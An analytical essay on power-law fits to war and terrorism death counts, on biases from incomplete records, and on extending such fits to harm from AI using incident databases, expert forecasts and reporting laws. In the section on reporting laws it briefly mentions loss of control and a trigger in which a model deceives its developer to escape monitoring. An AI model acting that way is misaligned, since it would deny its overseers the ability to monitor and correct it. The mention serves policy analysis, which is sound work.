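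The confidence interval for the main estimate implies that about 290 events lay above the cutoff of seven deaths. Restoring the deleted morgue and police totals would lower alpha from 2.31 to about 2.0 at the same cutoff, because two dozen of the totals are between 185 and 470 deaths. An analyst who treated Iraq Body Count's entries as single events would therefore have found a distribution of deaths on the border of having an infinite mean. Deleting the totals also removed many real single killings from the record, but these fall below the cutoff and do not affect the fit.

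### Exponents and test results

| Data | Cutoff | Alpha | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated list, lowest death counts, from May 2003 | 7 | 2.31 | 0.997 |
| The same, highest death counts | 3 | 2.16 | 0.43 |
| Lowest counts, without the three largest events | 8 | 2.42 | – |
| Lowest counts, from the invasion in March 2003 | 4 | 2.12 | – |

The p-values are too high, because Johnson and colleagues did not refit the curve to each synthetic sample. If sizes were continuous, refitting would reduce the p-value of 0.43 to about 0.2, and the power law would still pass. They also reported rejecting the lognormal for Iraq, with p below 0.001. But they tested the lognormal on events of every size and the power law only above its cutoff, so any small events missing from the record counted against the lognormal alone.

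Iraq's alpha rose to about 2.5 when measured in moving 400-day windows. An earlier version of the paper, *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism*, put the starting value at 1.8. Johnson and colleagues interpret the rise as a conventional war turning into an insurgency of small, short-lived groups. The way deaths were recorded could also explain it. The first window starts on 20 March 2003, and Iraq Body Count has entries dated that day with at least 1,473 deaths in Baghdad and 633 in Nasiriyah. These look like totals for weeks of fighting. If they were left in the data, alpha would have risen as the windows moved past them, even if the fighting had not changed.

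Whether a power law fits also depends on the years studied. Amara and McNab (2008), in *Scale Invariance with Specific Application to IED Violence in Iraq 2003-2007*, found that civilian deaths in Iraq Body Count followed a power law for 2003 to 2005 but no longer did once they added 2006 and 2007. They concluded that violence against civilians remained chaotic. But a longer record makes the test more likely to detect departures from a power law, and in 2006 and 2007 journalists often reported the bodies found across Baghdad in a day as one total. Refitting without these totals would show whether the rejection is due more to the violence or to the way journalists reported it.

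Fits to the leaked reports are harder to interpret. Donnay and Filimonov (2014), in *Views to a war*, found systematic differences between the media and military records of Iraq and fitted power laws to both for Baghdad. *In Search of Power-laws*, a Zero Intelligence Agents blog post on the leaked reports from Afghanistan, fixed the cutoff at one death, obtained an alpha of 1.82 and rejected the power law because alpha was not between 2 and 3. That reason is not valid, since a power law can have any alpha above 1, and the post did not run a goodness-of-fit test. Unrecorded small events also distort the fit most when the cutoff is one death. For Afghanistan, Johnson and colleagues used a different list and a cutoff of 13 and found an alpha of 2.45.

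### Matching one list against another

Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, searched for events from the leaked reports in Iraq Body Count. Iraq Body Count had done the same with a sample of the reports in 2010. The two studies agree on large events and disagree sharply on single killings. Ball and Price, in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count*, give both sets of results:

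| People killed, according to the leaked reports | Found by Carpenter and colleagues | Found by Iraq Body Count |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17.4% | 74% |
| 20 or more (Carpenter and colleagues) or the largest events (Iraq Body Count) | 94.1% | about 95% |

Ball and Price, who work at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, think both teams made mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues used *The Guardian*'s summary of the reports, which lacked details such as whether soldiers had taken a body to a morgue, so they probably missed some matches. Iraq Body Count probably accepted too many. For example, it matched its single entry for 35 bodies found across Baghdad on 1 November 2006 to 27 military reports that also total 35. The entry gives no names or neighbourhoods, so nobody can check whether they are the same 35 people. Michael Spagat, who works closely with Iraq Body Count, disagrees with Ball and Price's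 conclusions.

The number of sources per event is separate evidence that small events are missing. Iraq Body Count's website shows only some of its sources, but the project gave Ball and Price full counts for four months between 2007 and 2010. Events with one victim averaged 2.8 sources, those with 6 to 14 victims averaged 7.6, and those with 15 or more averaged 12.5. More than a quarter of the single killings had only one source, so many others probably had none and went unrecorded. Ball and Price know of no reliable way to estimate the number of missing events from these counts, because journalists follow one another's stories.

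The same problem affects the match rates. The share of military reports found in Iraq Body Count equals the project's chance of recording an event only if the two lists missed events independently. Les Roberts, who did the 2013 matching with two others, argued in *Wikileaks*, a BBC article about the release, that both lists probably oversample the largest events and miss single killings. If so, the events that the military recorded were also easier for journalists to find, and even 17.4% is too high an estimate of that chance.

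### What size-dependent reporting does to a power law

Let w(x) be the chance that an event with x deaths enters the record. As with the inclusion rules for wars and clashes, a power law for the events gives the recorded sizes a density proportional to

w(x) × x^(−alpha).

Let w(x) be the chance that an event of size x is recorded, and let g(x) be the slope of w on a log-log graph. On the same kind of graph, the density of recorded events falls at size x as if the exponent were alpha − g(x). If g is 0.5, an event 1% larger is about 0.5% more likely to be recorded. The behavior of g above the cutoff determines whether the exponent, the test or both are wrong.

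If every event above some size is recorded, w is 1 and g is zero there, so the tail keeps its true alpha. This also holds if w is below 1, as long as it is the same for all large events.

If true sizes follow a power law with exponent alpha, and the chance w of recording a clash with x deaths is proportional to x^g with a constant g, the recorded sizes also follow an exact power law, with exponent alpha − g, as in the earlier square-root example. No test on the recorded sizes alone can detect this. If w grew this way between 1 and 20 deaths in Iraq, the match rates of Carpenter and colleagues would give a g of 0.56, which would make an alpha of 2.5 look like 1.94. The match rates of Iraq Body Count would give a g of only 0.08.

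**Independent reports of each death.** Suppose each death has the same chance q of being reported, independently of the others, and compilers learn the full toll once one death is known. An event stays out of the record only if all its deaths go unreported, so

w(x) = 1 − (1 − q)^x.

For events much smaller than 1/q, this is close to q × x, and the record looks like a power law with an exponent of alpha − 1. For events much larger than 1/q, w is close to 1 and the exponent is right. In between, the curve bends. With a q of 0.05, the bend is around 20 deaths:

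| Deaths | Chance that the event is recorded | Apparent exponent if alpha is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.53 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.62 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.93 |
| 60 | 95% | 2.35 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.47 |

In a large sample, a power law fitted from five deaths upward would have an alpha of about 2.03 and a KS distance of about 0.045. The test would usually reject the power law, even though it is true, once the record had about 600 events above that cutoff. Raising the cutoff to 60 deaths would remove most of the error but keep only 6% of those events.

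Johnson and colleagues argue that under-reporting does not affect alpha. That is correct only if every toll is too low by the same proportion, whereas the match rates measure the share of events that are missing entirely.

For Iraq, the estimated bias depends on the dispute over matching. Using the 17.4% for single killings as q puts the bend near six deaths. The formula then predicts that 98% of events with 20 deaths are recorded, close to the 94.1% that Carpenter and colleagues found for events of 20 or more. If the true alpha is 2.5, a fit from seven deaths upward would give about 2.39 and a fit from three deaths about 2.21. With Iraq Body Count's 74%, the record would be nearly complete from three deaths upward and neither fit would be biased.

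At a cutoff of seven, the disagreement changes alpha by about 0.1, which is less than the sampling error (95% interval 2.18 to 2.48). The KS distance would be only about 0.02, and the test would need more than 3,000 events above the cutoff to detect it, while the fit had about 290. The two estimates from the integrated list, 2.31 with a cutoff of seven deaths and 2.16 with a cutoff of three, differ by about as much as expected from the lower match rate, but they also use different death counts.

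### Filling the gaps in the American Indian war

*Using Power Laws to Estimate Conflict Size* (Friedman 2014) estimates how many small engagements are missing from the record by measuring how far their recorded number falls short of what a power law predicts. This method assumes that engagement sizes follow a power law and that the record of large engagements is complete.

He merged six reference works, the largest of them a list compiled from US Army records, into a list of 2,537 engagements between 1776 and 1890, with 25,643 Native American and 10,476 US casualties. Casualties here are people killed, captured or mortally wounded, including noncombatants, so the exponents are not strictly comparable with those for deaths. He left out losses from disease and displacement, which were far larger.

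The standard recipe gave a cutoff of 20 casualties and an alpha of 2.21 for the Native American side, and a cutoff of 4 and an alpha of 2.00 for the US side. If m engagements lie at or above the cutoff, the law predicts that the number with exactly x casualties is

m × x^(−alpha) / (sum of k^(−alpha) over all whole numbers k from x_min upward).

Friedman applied this formula to every size below the cutoff. For the Native American side, m is about 275 and the sum is 0.0227:

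| Native American casualties | Recorded engagements | Predicted engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 12,111 |
| 2 | 138 | 2,618 |
| 3 | 107 | 1,068 |
| 10 | 48 | 75 |
| 15 | 34 | 30 |

The predictions add 27,718 Native American casualties, for a total of 53,361, but only 1,413 US casualties, for a total of 11,889. More than 90% of the missing engagements on the Native American side have three casualties or fewer.

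If Friedman's assumptions hold, the gaps in this record could cause a test to wrongly reject a power law. Fitting a power law to all 1,297 engagements with Native American casualties, with a cutoff of one casualty, would give an alpha of about 1.4. Under that fit, about a third of the engagements would have a single casualty, but 13% of the recorded ones do. The KS distance would be at least 0.2, about ten times the critical value. Raising the cutoff to 20 avoids the problem but discards four fifths of the data.

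The estimated total depends heavily on alpha. Raising alpha by one standard error, from 2.21 to 2.28, increases the estimate from 53,000 to about 61,000. Friedman resampled the engagements 10,000 times, choosing a new cutoff each time. The totals had a standard deviation of 13,330, and one sample gave 236,475.

His separate estimates for three periods raise a harder question:

| Period | Engagements with Native American casualties | Alpha | Recorded casualties | Estimated casualties |
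|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1814 | 68 | 1.68 | 4,163 | 4,605 |
| 1815–1864 | 531 | 2.16 | 12,547 | 23,729 |
| 1865–1890 | 698 | 2.38 | 8,933 | 27,355 |

Friedman points out that the three estimates add up to 55,689, close to the estimate for the whole period. But the method adds only 11% to the casualties of the earliest period and triples those of the latest, although the record of the 1780s probably has more gaps than that of the 1880s. If chroniclers of the early wars missed many medium-sized fights as well as small ones, alpha would come out too low. A low alpha predicts few missing skirmishes, so the method would find the fewest gaps in the least complete record. Alternatively, the early wars may really have had a heavier tail, since Britain was then backing tribes against the United States. The sizes of the clashes alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

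### Modelling the recording errors together

Gillespie (2017), in *Estimating the Number of Casualties in the American Indian War*, reanalysed Friedman's data without a cutoff. His model describes how a true casualty figure becomes a number in a book:

1. The true number of casualties, x, follows a power law from one upward.
2. The engagement enters the record with a chance of 1 − exp(−λ − μ(x − 1)). Here λ sets the chance for a single casualty and μ sets how fast the chance rises with size.
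3. The chronicler miscounts. The count follows a Poisson distribution around the true number, so larger engagements have larger errors.
4. With probability p, the chronicler rounds any count above two to the nearest five.

If λ equals μ, the second step is the formula for independent reports of each death. Gillespie gave every parameter a range of plausible values, such as 1.5 to 3 for alpha, and used Bayesian inference to find which combinations best explained the data. In a simulated war with 20,000 engagements, a true alpha of 2.2 and similar recording errors, the method's 95% intervals contained the true values of all four parameters.

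| | Friedman | Gillespie |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Native American side | 2.21 | about 2.1 |
| Alpha, US side | 2.00 | about 2.1 |
| Size from which the Native American record is complete, or 95% complete | 20 | 57 |
| The same for the US record | 4 | 10 |
| Native American casualties | 53,361 | about 60,000 |
| US casualties | 11,889 | about 11,500 |

Gillespie estimates that chroniclers recorded 46% of engagements with a single US casualty but 1% of those with a single Native American casualty. He estimates that the record of Native American casualties is 95% complete only for engagements with 57 or more. Friedman had treated that record as complete from 20 casualties, but Gillespie's parameters imply that roughly a third of engagements of that size are missing.

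The alpha of 2.1 for the Native American side does not fit well with the rest of the results. Gillespie estimates 20,551 engagements in all. At that alpha, about 390 recorded engagements should have 20 or more casualties, but the data have about 275. An alpha of 2.2, the value in his simulated war, predicts about 270.

Gillespie attributes the higher Native American total partly to rounding, which Friedman ignored. The data do show heaping at five, with 69 engagements having four Native American casualties, 126 having five and 51 having six. Some of this heaping comes from Friedman, who entered 5 when a source said "several" or "a few". He made similar substitutions for 70 reports on Native American casualties and 31 on US ones. The surplus at five is roughly 65 engagements on the Native American side and 20 on the US side, so his placeholders could account for most of it. Chroniclers probably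 rounded as well, since there is also a smaller surplus at ten and the two largest tolls are exactly 1,000 and 2,000.

The other difference is that Gillespie's estimates can't fall below the recorded number of casualties. Some of Friedman's resampled datasets did, which would mean the books list too many casualties.

### Assuming the law in order to fill the gaps

Both estimates of how much is missing depend on an assumed power law. Only the product w(x) × x^(−alpha) can be estimated from the record, so many pairs of w and alpha fit the same data. For example, an alpha of 2.7 with square-root reporting up to the largest engagement gives the same record as an alpha of 2.2 with engagements missing regardless of size, but the first war would have had far more skirmishes. Friedman excludes such cases by assuming that the record is complete above the cutoff, and Gillespie does so by choosing a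 formula for w that approaches 1 quickly. Gillespie tried two other formulas and reached similar conclusions, but both also approach 1.

Friedman's completed data can't be evidence for the power law, because he used the law to generate the engagements he added. A goodness-of-fit test on the full set would mostly check whether he generated them correctly.

The estimated Native American total depends heavily on the choice of a power law. A lognormal fits Friedman's data above the cutoff equally well (p = 0.93 for the difference) but gives 36,892 casualties, 31% fewer than the power law does. When Gillespie used a lognormal, his median estimate rose from 66,000 to about a million, which he attributes to the vague starting ranges he gave its parameters. The US total hardly changes in either study because the US records have few gaps, so the estimates are most reliable where the records are most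 complete.

Friedman defends his assumption partly with data. He grouped US combat deaths in Korea, Vietnam and the occupation of Iraq into incidents by date, place and unit. The military recorded nearly all of these deaths, so a power law should hold down to the smallest incidents if his assumption is right. In all three wars the recipe set the cutoff at one death, and the method correctly estimated that no deaths were missing. In the Indian wars, US casualties, which the Army had better reason to record, also follow the power law down to smaller sizes than Native American casualties do.

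This evidence makes the assumption more plausible, but it is weaker than it looks. Friedman gives no p-values for the three wars, and the recipe can give too low a cutoff, as it did with the radioactive half-lives. All three records also cover one modern army's losses. Raids on Native American villages may have had a different mix of sizes, with fewer single deaths than a power law predicts.

A more demanding check is possible with the same data. An analyst could randomly delete small incidents from the lists for Vietnam (47,537 combat deaths) and Korea (33,747), with a probability that depends on size as in the Indian wars, and then test how well each method recovers the total. Gillespie's simulation did this for a war constructed to follow a power law. Using real incidents would also show how large the error is when the law holds only approximately.

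## Using war exponents and incident records to estimate harm from AI

Friedman used a power law to estimate how many small engagements went unrecorded. Several writers have extrapolated the same formula to wars far larger than any on record to estimate the chance that a war kills everyone. One of them also applied the exponent for wars to disasters caused by AI, for which there is hardly any data on deaths to fit.

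### From battle deaths to human extinction

The researcher Stephen Clare estimated that the chance of an extinction-level war this century is just under 1%. He used a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to battle deaths, which gives each war about a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. If a war begins every two years, about 38 will begin before 2100, and the total risk is about 1.2%. Clare's estimate is a little lower because he allowed for the possibility that wars have become rarer.

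Clare and a co-author later asked whether the curve can be trusted that far. They pointed out that few studies of war sizes had compared the power law with other distributions. The data can't show where the curve bends, so they looked for something that would stop a war from growing. Public opposition and the difficulty of managing many fronts might do so, but weapons no longer seem to set a limit. The two concluded that extinction can't be ruled out.

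Vasco Grilo replied that a power law overstates the probability of the most extreme death tolls. He took combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, kept the worst tenth of the years (about 20), and fitted 111 kinds of distribution to them. The power law gave an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year, almost the same as Clare's estimate. The generalised Pareto distribution, which can have a finite upper limit, gave zero. Grilo preferred the median estimate from the 100 best-fitting distributions, which was about one in 16 trillion a year.

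The average of the same 100 results is 0.13% a year, about 20 billion times the median. Grilo rejects the average because a few badly chosen distributions can dominate it. But the distributions are rival hypotheses, so the chance of an event is the average of their estimates, weighted by how plausible each distribution is. Someone who gives the power law a 10% chance of being right must put the yearly risk at 0.0012% or more, whatever the estimates from the other 110 distributions. Grilo is right that equal weights make no sense for a list of curves taken from a software library, but that is a reason to choose better weights. Taking the median avoids that choice by ignoring how large the high estimates are.

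Clare accepted that his estimate was too high, but he did not believe a risk of one in trillions for a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads. He also objected to the use of yearly deaths, because a war that lasts several years supplies several similar data points and the fit treats them as independent.

### One war counted thirty times

Clare's objection to yearly deaths matters a great deal in Grilo's follow-up, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), which uses a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. The generalised Pareto distribution gave an extinction risk of 0.035% a year and the power law gave practically zero, the reverse of the earlier result.

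Grilo therefore relied on a different method. He fitted power laws to smaller and smaller groups of the worst years and watched the extinction risk fall. When the fit started at 0.034% of the world's population killed in a year, the risk was about the same as Clare's. Starting at 0.1% gave a risk of about 0.001%, and the 32 worst years alone gave about 9 in a trillion. He concluded that the tail drops steeply and that extinction through war is astronomically unlikely. (He fitted straight lines to logarithmic plots, the method that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman found unreliable.)

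The steep drop is probably an artefact. In the worst 5% of the 601 years, about 30 of them, war deaths were all between 0.6% and 1.0% of the world's population. Grilo traces the highest values to the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). If that war supplied most of the 32 points, the fit measured how evenly one war's deaths were spread over its years. Values that close together look like a tail that ends abruptly.

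The worst years fall in the Thirty Years' War only after a correction for missing records. Without it, they fall in the two world wars. Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue, estimated that it captures 3% to 5% of deaths in 1400 and 10% or more by the 1700s, but warned that this was little better than a wild guess. Grilo divided each year's deaths by the estimated share, which multiplies deaths in the early seventeenth century by 11 or 12. At 0.6% or more of humanity a year, thirty years of war would have killed at least 18%, or some 90 million of the roughly 500 million people then alive. Historians usually put the dead of the Thirty Years' War at under 10 million. Compilers mostly miss small and remote conflicts, so a multiplier meant for those shouldn't be applied to one of the best-known wars in Europe.

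None of this justifies Clare's 1% figure. Grilo is right that a pure power law must fail somewhere, since it makes going from 8 to 16 billion deaths as likely as going from 4 to 8 billion, and deaths can't exceed the world's population. But the yearly data don't show that the distribution departs from a power law well below that limit.

### A density exponent used as a tail index

Grilo also used the war data to test a forecast about AI. A participant in an online discussion had estimated a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance of extinction within a decade. He then used 1.60, the mean exponent in published fits to war deaths, as a tail index. With that index, an event that reaches some size has a chance of 0.1^1.60, or 2.5%, of becoming ten times larger. A 6% chance that everyone dies would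 then imply a 239% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the forecast looked incoherent.

But 1.60 is a density exponent, so the tail index is 0.60. The published values run from 1.35 to 1.74, and the highest is González-Val's alpha for battle deaths. The size of the Second World War also fits a tail index of 0.60 much better than 1.60. Clauset's list has 51 wars above 7,061 battle deaths, and the largest, the Second World War, had about 2,360 times that many. Among the 51, we would expect 0.5 wars at least that large if the tail index is 0.60, but only 0.0002 if it is 1.60. In the second case, the chance of even one such war would be about 1 in 5,000.

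With the correct tail index of 0.60, an event that reaches a given death toll has a 25% chance (0.1^0.60) of reaching ten times that toll. The 6% forecast then implies a 24% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies, which is high but possible.

| Share of humanity killed | Expected events in ten years, tail index 1.60 | Expected events in ten years, tail index 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
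| 10% or more | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 1% or more | 95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1% or more | 3,800 | 3.8 |

The argument still applies to someone who believes both the 6% and the war exponent, because they should expect about four AI disasters with 8 million or more deaths in the same decade. But the forecaster rejected the exponent and expected superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or nobody. An all-or-nothing risk has no exponent, and whether small disasters happen is weak evidence about it. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI disasters come in all sizes, as wars do, and fits to war deaths can't settle that.

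Even when an analyst uses the right kind of exponent, small errors in it have a larger effect on estimates further above the cutoff. The probability that an event above the cutoff is at least 10,000 times as large as the cutoff is 1% with a tail index of 0.5 and 0.16% with a tail index of 0.7. With Clauset's cutoff, that is an event with at least 71 million battle deaths. Extinction is more than a million times the cutoff, and there the two probabilities are 0.09% and 0.006%, a factor of 16. Clauset's alpha for interstate wars and González-Val's for all wars involving states also differ by about 0.2. In the example of wars with steady fighting, a twelve-month threshold produced a bias of 0.15, which is only a little smaller.

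### What the databases of AI incidents contain

A better approach would be to fit a curve to deaths that AI has caused. Three public collections come closest to a record of them, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news media. It counts an event as an incident only if harm occurred, but it also lists hazards, which are potential dangers. The MIT AI Incident Tracker grades cases from the AI Incident Database.

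The AI incident databases include cases without deaths, and most cases concern other harms. In the June 2026 export of the MIT data, the largest group is harm by malicious actors, with 567 of 1,498 incidents, and other groups concern discrimination, misinformation or privacy. A fit to deaths can leave out the non-fatal cases, but it could be distorted if some fatal ones are missing, and the databases rely on the press. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that news-sourced databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harm. If a crash that kills ten is more likely to appear than a crash that kills one, the estimated alpha will be too low, as in Iraq.

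Incident counts based on press reports can rarely be checked against mandatory reports, but California makes this possible for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The state recorded at least one collision every month and as many as 22, while the database never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month and had none in 46 of the months. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match. The two records differ somewhat in coverage, because the database includes incidents outside California and cars under human supervision, but nobody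 could reconstruct the state's record from the press reports.

The size of an entry is just as unreliable. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases in total. Of those 12, six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composites, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. The composites probably account for nearly all of the 2025 total. Fitting a curve to these 12 sizes would repeat the mistake of treating Iraqi morgue totals as single attacks.

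Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of the same kind by one model count as one incident or many. If a chatbot's fault contributes to 40 suicides in a year, compilers could record one event with 40 deaths or 40 events with one death each. Recording one event lowers alpha and recording 40 raises it, just as merging or dividing clashes does in war data.

Rising record losses don't show the shape of the tail either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, argues that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses rise, and warns that losses could become heavy-tailed. Its examples range from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy to lawsuits over wrongful deaths. But the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, so wider use of AI could produce record losses even if the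 tail stayed the same.

### Why severity grades have no exponent

The MIT data seem useful where death counts are missing, because every incident has a severity rating from 0 to 5 for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and environmental. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. An analyst might hope to treat these levels like Richardson's magnitudes.

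Richardson's classes work because their edges are known numbers of deaths, each ten times the last. The MIT levels are only ordered. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, stress that nothing justifies treating the distances between them as equal. They report that 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and 10 have a rating of 5, so the number falls by a factor of about 3.3 per level on average. To turn that into an exponent, the analyst has to decide how much worse each level is than the one below:

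| Assumed ratio between levels | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 10 times as severe | 1.52 |
| 3 times | 2.08 |
| 2 times | 2.72 |

The first value implies an infinite mean, and the other two imply a finite mean with an infinite variance. If the levels rose by equal steps instead of equal ratios, the same steady decline would produce an exponential distribution, which has no heavy tail.

If the counts fall from each level to the next, the analyst can match them exactly with a power law of any alpha by choosing where to place the edges between levels. A goodness-of-fit test would therefore never reject the power law, and an exponent from such data would come entirely from the assumed edges.

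The grades may also measure something other than the harm of interest. Abraham and colleagues weighted 75 self-driving incidents by severity, using the rating of national-security impact in their data. Of these, 33 were in the lowest category, 39 in the next, three in "substantial" and none in "severe". Neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car was rated "severe", while allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driving software were rated "substantial". Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the field is a poor proxy for physical harm. The result doesn't show that the MIT physical ratings have the same fault, but it does show why a grade can't replace a count of deaths. With weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 for the four levels, they found a slight upward trend in severity (p = 0.078) that different weights could change.

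A severity scale with a top level also allows no claims about the far tail of language model errors, as *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) states. The paper fits curves to the severity of errors by 21 models, graded on a scale with eight positive levels. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, and neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any. The paper uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean that the counts fall more slowly than an exponential.

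### Which deaths companies must report

Mandatory incident reports could avoid the bias of press coverage, but whether analysts could fit a power law to the resulting data depends on which incidents must be reported.

Under the EU's AI Act, a single death is a "serious incident" if an AI system caused it directly or indirectly, and it must be reported within 10 days. Other triggers include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The reporting duty covers only "high-risk" systems and the most capable general-purpose models, so many uses of AI fall outside it.

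California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has several triggers, so summaries that mention only one figure are misleading. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the threshold for a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. But Sidhu and colleagues quote two other triggers that need only one death or injury: theft or unauthorised use of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control of a model. A fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, needs no injury. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, adopts the same definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured.

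A threshold on the toll itself leaves alpha unchanged, so California's threshold of 50 deaths would not bias a fit that started at 51, but it would leave very little data. If deadly incidents followed a power law from one death upward with an alpha of 2.5, about one in 720 would kill more than 50 people, and it would take some 36,000 deadly incidents to collect the 50 events that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman recommend. Adding the cases with a single death would be worse, because they qualify by cause and not by size. The record would then contain small tolls from stolen models and almost no small tolls from ordinary misuse.

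The European trigger is therefore the only one of these that could yield a usable list of deaths, with a cutoff as low as one. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. Gomez and colleagues add that a developer often can't see harm that happens outside its own systems, and that neither law provides for adding up many small harms with a common cause. A large accident would reach the authorities anyway, while a single death in which a chatbot played some part might never be linked to the chatbot. Reporting would therefore still depend on the size of the event, even though the rule appears to have no threshold.

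### Are deaths from misused AI draws from the historical record?

Since no AI record can be fitted yet, an analyst may use the records of wars and attacks instead, which is reasonable for some deaths. A bomber who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, a target and a way past the police, and START would record the result as a terrorist attack like any other. New weapons also appeared throughout the centuries covered by the war data, as Grilo points out, so the historical distribution already includes the effects of technological change. A long record of real deaths also has an advantage over speculation.

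The case against using past records to estimate harm from AI is strongest for the largest events. If AI-assisted attacks were draws from the 1968–2007 record, with 994 attacks that killed at least ten people and an alpha of 2.4, the chance of an attack that kills at least 100,000 people would be about 0.006% a year. But biosecurity experts worry about a different kind of attack, in which an engineered disease keeps spreading after its release. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The experts predicted that the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise substantially if language models passed certain tests of ability. If they are right, the past frequency would no longer be a good guide once models pass those tests.

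A few AI-assisted epidemics among thousands of ordinary bombings would be enough to make the historical exponent useless. They could account for most of the largest death tolls while the fit still passed the test, as in the earlier mixture of attacks from rich countries and elsewhere. Accidents and loss of control resemble the historical record even less, because they can kill people without anyone intending to. The attack data are therefore a sensible starting point for estimating harm from misuse with conventional weapons, but they are close to irrelevant for engineered epidemics or loss of control.

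Expert forecasts reflect this difference. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel for the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong record) 70%, and the public 35%. The panel also estimated the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table compares these later estimates with what a power law would predict from the 62%, if every event covered by the first question killed at least 50 people.

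| Basis | Chance by 2050 that AI kills a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|
| Attack exponent (alpha 2.4) | 1 in 13 billion |
| War exponent (alpha 1.6) | 1 in 22,000 |
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 1% |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 5% |

The experts' answers are at least 200 times as high as the war exponent implies. A power law that fit both their answers and the 62% would need an alpha of 1.2 to 1.3, lower than in any published fit to war deaths. The experts evidently don't think of AI catastrophe as a scaled-up small accident. Their answers could also be too high, and we can't tell from this comparison whether they are.

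Surveys of experts also disagree with one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks by the chance that each would lead to a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. They gave 18 of the risks more than 10% each and the other six more than 5% each. These probabilities add up to more than two expected catastrophes in five years, although one disaster could count under several risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of a first event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2031 at only about 15%, based on a 62% chance that such an event ever happens and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, the first comes that early. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) attributes the reliance on such guesses to the lack of empirical evidence, and suggests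 that analysts use methods for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.
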